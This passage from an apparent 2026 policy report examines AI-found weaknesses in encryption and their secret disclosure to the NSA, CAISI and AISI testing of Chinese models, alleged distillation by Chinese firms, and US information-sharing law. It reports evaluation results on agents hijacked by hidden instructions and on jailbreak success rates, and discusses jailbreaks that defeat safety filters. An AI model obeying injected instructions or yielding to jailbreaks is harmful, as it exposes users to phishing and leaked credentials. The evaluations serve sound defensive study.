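The NSA was a sensible place to take the findings because it has spent decades designing and attacking codes, and it says it employs more mathematicians than any other American organisation. It could also answer questions that a university cryptographer couldn't, such as which military systems use the affected algorithms and whether intercepts show a foreign state working on the same idea.

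The NSA's guidance suggests that its staff understood the findings well enough to change established policy. The agency had long discouraged hybrids, which combine an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both, but in the guidance it accepted them. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, praised the decision and thinks the NSA made it because a hybrid is the fastest option for most operators.

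But checking the mathematics doesn't require secret knowledge. Academic cryptographers assessed the lattice papers within days, and could probably have assessed the other findings if they had seen them. Some may have done so in private, since Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. The NSA's advantage was that it could check the work without showing it to anyone outside a cleared group.

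There is only limited public confirmation that its judgement was right. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is reassuring, but they haven't said whether they found the same ones. The NCSC called the discovery valid, but Whitehouse didn't say whether British mathematicians had checked it or relied on the American assessment.

The NSA may already have known about the weaknesses and kept quiet so that it could use them. Soghoian argues that, if so, it deprived everyone of time for a cheaper and safer migration. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Whitehouse's word "new" is only weak evidence against this suspicion, because the NSA guards its code-breaking successes more closely than almost anything else. The NCSC's spokesman might not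 know about one and couldn't reveal it if he did. The NSA's part in a compromised NIST standard years earlier makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

### The missing civilian institutes

CAISI and the NSA both received the companies' reports, according to VandeHei, but nothing public shows what CAISI did with them. CAISI didn't sign the 2 December warning.

CAISI's parent body, NIST, writes the encryption standards that civilian agencies and most companies follow, so CAISI could have taken a warning from AI companies straight to the people responsible for those standards. Yet NIST said nothing until 5.30 pm on 3 December, and its expression of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. It urged organisations to speed up their move and promised to reconsider how long the older algorithms will be safe. Either CAISI hadn't told NIST's cryptographers about the private findings,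 or they knew and couldn't discuss them.

Britain's AISI doesn't appear in the public account. The NCSC heard from its American partner, through an intelligence relationship decades older than either institute. The case is therefore good evidence that close ties between AI companies and the NSA are valuable, but weak evidence that a civilian institute adds anything to them.

The companies' behaviour is more encouraging. Although they are rivals with strong commercial reasons not to alarm their customers, they reported weaknesses that they could have kept to themselves. No law required them to do so, and the NSA was only beginning its reviews under Executive Order 14409 in those months.

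### How much time defenders gained

Operators outside the group that was told early learned of the problem on 2 December. That was six months after the first reports reached the government if they arrived in early June, or about ten weeks after if they arrived at the very end of summer.

Whether secrecy helped defenders depends on the alternative. It gave them a head start compared with publishing the methods in the summer, which would have let attackers start improving them while most defenders were still listing their equipment. But the companies could also have told the government everything and asked it to issue a short public warning immediately, without describing the method, which is roughly what the agencies did in December. Compared with that earlier warning, defenders lost between ten weeks and six months, and any vulnerable traffic that a foreign agency recorded in that time can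 no longer be protected.

Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw tell the manufacturer privately and publish once it has a fix. No single manufacturer can fix an encryption algorithm, because thousands of organisations have built it into their own products. Private disclosure can still help if it reaches the few companies that carry much of the internet's traffic. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, one of those companies, said it had been briefed but did not say when. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement without doing anything. Hospitals and factories with old equipment will not get it automatically.

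The people who knew the details also reacted very differently from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadlines forward by years. The NCSC kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, although Whitehouse stressed that the date wasn't optional. *Cryptographic agility* (NCSC, 2026), published the same day, warned that cryptography was developing faster than usual and that organisations' plans needed to keep pace. The NCSC may think the attack will remain impractical for years, or it may doubt that hospitals and councils can move faster.

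### Guesswork and a falling market

Because no algorithm had been named, experts searched the NSA's guidance for clues. In it, the NSA told operators to look for several older methods, including every elliptic curve except two large ones. Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He noted that the NSA still allowed RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps.

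Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified the same larger curve and RSA key size, so both would probably have appeared in the new document even without an attack. Prince told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, but later advised them only to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, called "not very clear".

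The people who could settle this disagreement aren't free to do so, which would be a problem for a hospital whose medical devices can't yet use ML-DSA. If Valsorda is right, switching from 256-bit curve signatures to RSA would make the devices safer, but if Prince's first advice was right, the switch would cost the hospital money and risk breaking the devices for little benefit.

Another rumour added to the alarm. According to Soghoian, the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of the 256-bit curves was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that is meaningfully faster than it should be, so a broken curve is not necessarily an emergency. Breaking such a curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new method needed 2¹⁰⁰, a machine that did a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. If it needed 2⁸⁰, the same machine would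 take two weeks.

Bitcoin fell to a two-year low, Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* on 3 December, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Bitcoin's owners had reason to worry, because the signatures that authorise payments use elliptic curves and nobody would say whether those were safe. But secrecy doesn't explain the whole fall, because rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption, had already unsettled people, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*. And if Bitcoin's curve turns out to be weak, an open announcement would have hurt the price at least as much.

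### The secret and open routes compared

| Step | Weaknesses reported in private | Lattice results |
|---|---|---|
| First public account | US agencies, 2 December, with no algorithm named | Anthropic's papers, 30 November |
| Who could check the work | Officials and experts bound to secrecy | Any cryptographer |
| Verdict | New and valid, but no immediate and widespread threat | Interesting, but no threat to encryption in use |
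| Advice to operators | Move to post-quantum standards faster | Keep moving to the same standards |
| Unknown on 8 December | Algorithms, cost of the attack, dates of discovery | How far others can improve the attack |

People answered the technical questions much faster when the findings were handled openly. The lattice papers still caused alarm and received more attention than Valsorda thought they deserved, but people could correct mistakes. By contrast, a week after the NSA's warning, experts still couldn't agree on which current algorithms to avoid.

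However, the comparison favours openness more than it should, because Anthropic published only results that were safe to publish. Nobody could use the lattice attack without a quantum computer, and the July attacks didn't threaten any system in use. None of these cases shows what would happen if a company published a practical attack on encryption that billions of people depend on.

For some findings, a company might be able to prove that its attack works without revealing how. Outsiders could give it a puzzle based on a shortened version of the algorithm, too hard for known methods, and ask for the secret number. But attackers would learn from a correct answer which algorithm to study, and the test would fail if the new method were better than known ones only on the full-size algorithm.

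### Proposals for lasting controls

The NSA is considering making some of this secrecy permanent. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on two sources, that the agency is weighing sweeping restrictions on cryptography research by AI companies. Researchers who do sensitive code-breaking work would need security clearances, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding safeguards against new attacks on widely used algorithms.

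Clearances would make theft less likely, but long waits for vetting and limits on foreign nationals would exclude many of the researchers best able to do the work. The first look is more troubling because it raises the same conflict of interest as the NSA's role in the Treasury's clearinghouse. There is also a legal question about whether the government may classify research that a private company has paid for.

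Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts argue such controls would harm national security. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The argument is persuasive if foreign developers are only months behind, but less so if they would need to steal the American work to catch up, as intelligence officials reportedly fear.

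### Was the early secrecy right?

The case for hiding the method is strong. Replacing the old algorithms will take years, and publication would have helped attackers immediately.

The case for hiding that the problem existed is weaker, because the same slow migration is a reason to warn people early. Officials needed some time to check the mathematics, since a false alarm about the world's encryption would have been expensive and made the next warning less credible. They may also have worried that even a vague warning would tell foreign code-breakers where to look, and Valsorda's quick deductions show that this was reasonable. But they accepted that risk in December and haven't explained why it was too great in September or October.

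How much harm the delay did, and how much the secrecy prevented, depends mostly on facts that remain secret. Both amounts are large if a rich state could afford the attack and small if no government could. The discovery dates would also help in judging the response. If a company found a weakness in November, the public warning on 2 December was part of a fast and careful response, but if it found the weakness in June, the warning came after a wait of half a year. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding these dates along with their methods, although the dates would be far less useful to an attacker.

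## Intelligence on Chinese AI development

The case for restricting American code-breaking research depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are. Civilian institutes can measure some of that gap by testing the models Chinese companies release. Intelligence agencies have to supply most of the other information, including what those companies haven't released, how many chips they own and what the Chinese army does with their models.

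### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, alarmed Washington in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. CAISI published its first evaluation of the company's models that September. It compared R1 and two later models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

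The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

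The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "American AI dominates" when he announced the results, but the tests support a narrower conclusion. Vulnerability to hijacking and jailbreaks matters to a business choosing a model, but a foreign army that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers can retrain it to obey. Only the capability scores are relevant to China's strength, and they soon go out of date.

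CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 estimated the size of the gap more directly. CAISI took results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and used a method from school exams to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. It then compared the best Chinese and American models over time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
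|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (unpublished tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly unpublished tasks) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

A 400-point lead on the ability scale means ten times the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek means about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

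DeepSeek reported results that placed V4 Pro two months behind American models, while CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro came close to the American models on well-known science and mathematics tests but fell far behind on unpublished tasks. A developer can report its scores accurately and still choose flattering benchmarks or train its model towards public ones. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, although it had to estimate DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

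DeepSeek had become more competitive on cost. In 2025 one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's on average, but V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI continued to publish assessments of Chinese models after the White House ordered a pause in its public reports in June. NIST's website lists later assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese, but no new evaluation devoted to an American model. The pause therefore seems to have mainly affected reports on American models, which leaves the public better informed about weaknesses in foreign models than in American ones.

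### The gap in hacking ability

AISI measured the gap in hacking ability separately, using open-weight models. In July 2026 it tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on practice networks, including The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview had been the first to finish in April.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considered the range results weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks. It also warned that the estimate couldn't be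 used to predict how soon open models would match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the week after its launch on 16 July, before anyone could download it. It finished The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber test, in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that it was much less reliable than the leading models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on flaws in Chrome's software, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.

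Price complicates the comparison. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so an attacker could afford about 70 V4 Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if success were partly luck, but not if V4 Pro got stuck at the same step every time.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

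### What a released model cannot show

Tests of released models make China look further behind than it is if a Chinese company keeps its best model for itself or the state. American companies may also withhold their best models, so the gap between the two countries' best unreleased models could be larger or smaller than eight months.

A developer's computing power is also hard to judge by testing its model. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, but this covered only a narrow part of its spending. *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, calculated that 10,000 of the company's older Nvidia chips alone would have cost close to $80 million. The paper found no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's account of its costs, but the only source for that account was the company itself. Purchase records, smugglers' messages or a source inside the company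 could settle the matter, but an institute that tests models has none of these.

Theft of a model's weights is even harder to detect. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without training it, and University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* concludes that outsiders can't determine whether this happened in DeepSeek's case. The paper describes theft as unlikely because there were no visible secondary signs, but adds that probably only the victim would notice. An agency that intercepted the thieves' messages might know before the victim did.

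Public sources reveal some military use of Chinese AI. Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found that DeepSeek had become part of the Chinese army's work to modernise its medical services, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. But medical use is weak evidence about weapons, and even weaker evidence about whether Chinese leaders would slow their own developers if America did the same. Intelligence agencies may not be able to learn what those leaders would do even from good intercepts, because the leaders may not have decided.

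### The Action Plan's request for intelligence

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommended that the government collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It called for CAISI to do this with the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the president's science office. This was in effect a proposal for fusion, though the plan did not specify whether that would mean liaison or joint teams.

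In its response to the plan, the think tank IAPS welcomed the monitoring but noted that DeepSeek had surprised many policymakers even though some public sources had been describing its importance for months. Someone needed to read those sources, understand them and get an official to listen, and secret collection would not have done that. A civilian institute can do this work without security clearances.

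The visible results are mostly publications. CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models under another part of the plan, which required it to study them and publish its findings. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. The administration planned to share intelligence about this with American companies, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). The security agencies issued their public warning in September.

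The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports some progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations. It is less clear whether intelligence on foreign projects reaches CAISI's testers. CAISI advertised for a cyber specialist with access to classified intelligence, which suggests that it wanted such intelligence, but none of its published evaluations relies on it.

### The September advisory

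Distillation means training a "student" model to produce answers similar to those of a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student on the best answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, and Anthropic also restricts access by region.

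On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six Chinese companies of systematically breaking such rules: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers called "transfer stations", spread requests over many services, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

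The agencies claimed that distillation happened, that it was the "critical core" of the companies' work, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. Each claim is harder to prove than the one before. American intelligence analysts are supposed to use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. Saying that the government knew about the distillation is also a much weaker charge than saying that it directed it.

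American companies had already published evidence for the basic claim. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used outside routers to hide their origin, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Lawfare noted that Google had described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini. If the exchanges Anthropic reported averaged only 500 tokens, they would total about eight billion, so the agencies' "billions of tokens" could refer entirely to activity that Anthropic had announced in February.

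These companies stand to benefit if officials believe that Chinese rivals are copying, because officials may then restrict rivals that compete with them on price. The figures could still be accurate, but outsiders haven't seen the account records behind them.

The best independent evidence of distillation comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and published its findings in November (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material in other languages. These papers, which could be found without intercepts, prove that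 distillation took place openly, but on a far smaller scale than the agencies alleged.

The advisory seems to draw on more than American companies' records. It lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used. OpenAI released that model for anyone to download, so OpenAI's logs wouldn't show its use on Moonshot's own computers. The agencies may have learned of it from intelligence or from something Moonshot published. Including the model also slightly weakens the charge, since using a freely downloadable model isn't unauthorised access.

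Some details in the agencies' claims are inconsistent. The agencies said that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1's release. The list is more plausible if "R1 and V3" includes later updates, but the end date is still wrong. The agencies also said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The June export controls had taken Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks, so it was available for at most 19 days before Kimi K3's launch. Moonshot could have collected a lot of data in that time, but could have used it only in the last stage of training.

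These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but three agencies released a document with a dating error that anyone could find, and that is a reason for caution about the claims outsiders can't check. Readers also can't tell whether the agencies removed their evidence to protect sources or never had much.

University of Virginia researchers suggest looking for traces of the teacher model in the student model's language and measuring how similar the two are. The civilian institutes CAISI and AISI both had Kimi K3 in July and could have helped by comparing its answers with those of Fable 5. Similarity alone wouldn't prove misconduct, because the internet is full of text that Claude wrote, but an unusually close match together with Anthropic's records would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

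### How China replied

The next day, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) rejected the charges as having "neither a factual nor a legal basis". China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused the US government of using security agencies to protect a few companies' profits. It offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the US government punished Chinese companies. The Associated Press (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to its questions.

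The ministry's denial is stronger on the law than on the facts. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and breaking a website's terms is usually a matter for the company and its customer. But the ministry did not address the fake accounts or resellers, and Chinese researchers' own papers show that some of them distilled American models. Its point about double standards can also be answered, since Chinese companies that release open models generally invite others to build on them, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not. American companies are in a weaker position when they complain about taking without permission in general because, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out, artists, authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work.

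Chinese officials had been less absolute in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They made no firm commitments.

### The NSA and foreign spying

The agencies also advised American AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they found with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. On 8 December, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was working with the companies directly. Countering foreign spying is a wider task than stopping distillation, because spies may also want a model's weights, its training methods or an informant on the staff.

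Anthropic's February figures of 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. A typical account could therefore pass for a busy customer's, which is why a company might want help. Anthropic can see the payments, the timing and the questions, while the NSA may know from intercepts who owns a reseller or which engineer has been told to collect the answers. If the agency shared a few network addresses, Anthropic could connect accounts that had looked unrelated and send back new addresses for the NSA to follow.

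The company would have little chance to check such a tip, though. If the NSA were mistaken, Anthropic might cut off an innocent customer or, on the agencies' advice, quietly give that customer worse answers. A customer can complain about being blocked but may never notice subtly altered answers, so companies would be wise to alter them only when their own records support the accusation.

### The missile gap

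American intelligence has been badly wrong before about a rival's most important technology. In August 1958, a year after the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile, American analysts estimated it could have 500 by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that America was falling behind. In September 1961 the analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably between four and six.

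The analysts had based their estimates on how many missiles Soviet factories could build rather than how many Soviet leaders had ordered. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. His government had actually decided to build few of the first model, which was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, and to wait for better ones. Spy planes had photographed only parts of the country, so the analysts couldn't rule out missiles elsewhere. Institutional interests also affected the estimates. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, which would have had to compete with it for money.

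Estimates of Chinese AI could go wrong in the same way. An analyst who counts chips learns what a company could train, but not whether it is training one large model or serving millions of customers with small ones. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the programs inside it. However, CAISI can download DeepSeek's latest model and test it, which the analysts of 1958 couldn't do with a Soviet missile. Any estimate of Chinese ability has to be consistent with the result.

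### Do threat estimates speed up a race?

Critics argue that threat estimates can help create the danger they describe. If American officials believe that China is close behind, they will be reluctant to slow their own companies, and Chinese officials who see America hurrying will conclude that they must hurry too. President Trump rejected the first draft of his June order for fear of losing ground to China, which shows how directly such beliefs can affect safety policy. Delay also matters more when the lead is small. If a 30-day review delayed a release by the full 30 days, it would use up half of a two-month lead but only an eighth of an eight-month one.

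Governments can also favour whichever estimate suits them. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. If so, China's progress doesn't show that American chip export restrictions have failed, and tighter controls on access look sensible. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on the day of the advisory that China "can never get ahead of us" because it copies. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the accusations as part of a new round of technology controls.

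The best reply is that officials who lack intelligence still guess. Belief in the missile gap grew out of missing information, and satellite photographs did more than anything else to end it. Policymakers who had ignored public reports on DeepSeek were more alarmed by R1 than they needed to be. Ignorance can also make people complacent. Defenders who thought open models were two years behind would waste the few months that AISI says they have.

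But better information was slow to help in the 1960s. President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, but he wouldn't reveal the spy-plane evidence that supported him during the 1960 campaign. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, yet America still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Accurate intelligence does little to calm a public argument while it stays secret. This is a strong reason to let CAISI and AISI publish their measurements, even when agencies hold better evidence that they can't release.

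Published measurements could also test the claim about distillation. If distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, blocking it should widen the gap in CAISI's and AISI's next evaluations. If the gap stays the same, either the blocking has failed or the claim was wrong. A wider gap wouldn't settle the question, because Washington also tightened China's access to chips in November, which could have the same effect.

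## Laws that permit and limit sharing

Checking the American accusations about Kimi K3 would require Anthropic's customer records, an institute's tests and perhaps an NSA intercept. Different laws govern who may hand over each. Neither the US nor Britain has a single statute covering exchanges among AI companies, civilian institutes and intelligence agencies. Officials instead rely on laws about hacking, privacy, trade secrets and official secrecy, nearly all of which predate the institutes.

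### An invented disclosure

The following hypothetical case involves real laws. An American AI company tests a model it plans to release in January. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in a controller used in electricity substations and writes a working attack. In a separate test, it gives a novice useful help with growing a dangerous virus.

Meanwhile, the company's monitoring software flags an American customer living in Ohio who uses an older model. The customer has pasted in scans of a real power company's network and asked how to get into its controllers. The logs also include questions about a divorce, opinions about a senator, and the name of a friend in Leeds who has offered to help.

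The company gives the test report and the logs to CAISI. CAISI passes them to the NSA, which tells GCHQ.

### From the company to CAISI

The main American law on giving the government information about hacking is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2018), lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with any federal agency for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would forbid it. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify such things as a security flaw, a way to exploit one, hostile probing of a network, or the harm an attack has done.

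The override matters most for the logs. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that carry or store the public's messages from volunteering the contents to the government, with exceptions for consent and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It's debatable whether a chatbot conversation counts as such a message, but the company wouldn't have to settle that if it shared only threat indicators. It also helps that the company found the logs through its own monitoring. If CAISI had asked it to search, a court could treat the company as the government's agent and apply the constitutional limits on searches.

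The flaw and the attack clearly qualify as indicators. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives almost the same example, a researcher who shares a technique for breaking into an industrial control system. The customer's scans, account name and network address probably qualify too, because they help identify someone who is probing a power company.

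Before sharing, the company has to remove any personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. That includes the details about the divorce and the senator, but the friend's name can stay if the friend appears from the logs to be part of the plan. The two departments advise particular care with users' messages. They also warn that sharing the entire contents of a hacked computer may fall outside the Act, and that the same limits apply to sharing network logs in bulk. A company that sent two weeks of unedited conversations could therefore lose its protection.

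Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing an indicator with the government through the Department of Homeland Security's system, which accepts automated feeds, web forms and email. If the company goes straight to CAISI instead, the sharing is still lawful but this immunity doesn't apply, even if CAISI immediately forwards everything to Homeland Security. The safest course is to report to Homeland Security first and talk to CAISI afterwards, because the immunity also covers follow-up conversations that explain a threat or help to develop a defence.

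Congress kept the NSA from running this system. The president may choose a second agency to receive indicators, but not the NSA or any other part of the Defense Department. Homeland Security must still forward automated reports to the Defense Department and others in real time. The NSA can therefore see an indicator quickly, but a company that hands one directly to the NSA gets no immunity for doing so.

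Any agency may then use the indicator for cybersecurity, to prevent specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute certain crimes, including hacking and espionage. No agency may use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, although officials may draw on it when they write security rules for information systems. Agencies also may not release it under the Freedom of Information Act. The law helps the power company less, because it does not require anyone who receives an indicator to warn the people at risk.

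### When a danger isn't a threat indicator

The finding in the test report that officials most need to know is that a model can find and exploit flaws by itself, but this finding fits the 2015 Act badly. The flaw in the controller and the attack are both indicators under the Act, while the model's ability is a fact about a tool rather than a particular flaw. The definition of an indicator also includes "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", but Congress defined a threat as an action, and a model that nobody has released or misused isn't yet part of one.

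The company's lawyer could reply that defenders need to know how often and how cheaply an attack works. Under the departments' guidance, background information can qualify when someone needs it to describe a threat. That argument is good for a score attached to one attack but much weaker for a general result, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's record on the Zero Energy range.

Jailbreaks also may not qualify as indicators. A method of defeating a "security control" is an indicator, but the Act covers only controls that protect an information system or the information on it. A filter that stops a model from writing malware arguably protects other people's systems, but one that stops it from explaining how to grow a virus protects people, so a way round that filter probably isn't an indicator. The virus result in the company's report isn't one either, even though the government may use indicators to prevent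 an attack with a weapon of mass destruction.

The company can still report the virus result, because it is free to describe its own tests. But this finding, which could matter most to public safety, has the least legal protection, because neither the ban on regulatory use nor the guaranteed exemption from information requests applies to it.

Distillation raises a different problem, because the Act excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service. The exclusion may not cover the campaigns that American agencies alleged in September 2026, because those also involved fake accounts and some of the terms were for businesses. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He thinks the present definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*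 (2026). But he wants Congress to update them, and gives distillation attacks as an example.

### A law that keeps expiring

The company also has to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force on the day it shares information. Congress let the act lapse on 30 September 2025. A funding law revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy). After another lapse of a few days, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026 that also covered the earlier gap (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Lawmakers then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

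On 8 December, House members introduced a bill to extend the law again, to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*). Neither chamber had passed it. A report the company sent on 10 December would have full protection, but one sent two days later might have none. Information shared before an expiry date stays protected, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that companies can't make long-term plans on this basis.

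Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law because he wants to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an issue that has little to do with threat indicators. Banks, utilities and other industries are asking for protection until 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. They may get it when Democrats take over the Senate in January, because Maggie Hassan, the likely next chair, has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal.

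### From CAISI to the NSA

CAISI may pass threat indicators to the NSA for any purpose the 2015 Act allows. Any other sharing depends on its agreement with the company and on the laws that limit what civilian agencies disclose.

The Privacy Act of 1974 mainly protects American citizens and permanent residents. It covers records that an agency looks up by a person's name, number or other identifier, and forbids the agency to disclose them without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. CAISI would probably rely on the exception for a "routine use". The use must be compatible with the reason for collecting the record, and the agency must announce it in advance in the Federal Register. Another exception covers compelling danger to someone's health or safety, but the agency then has to send a notice to the person's last known address, which in this case would warn the suspect.

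The Act's main limits on disclosure don't apply if CAISI files the logs by date or by model and never looks them up by customer. But a general rule also bars keeping records of how Americans exercise their freedom of speech, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. CAISI isn't a law enforcement body, so it has its own reason to want the senator left out.

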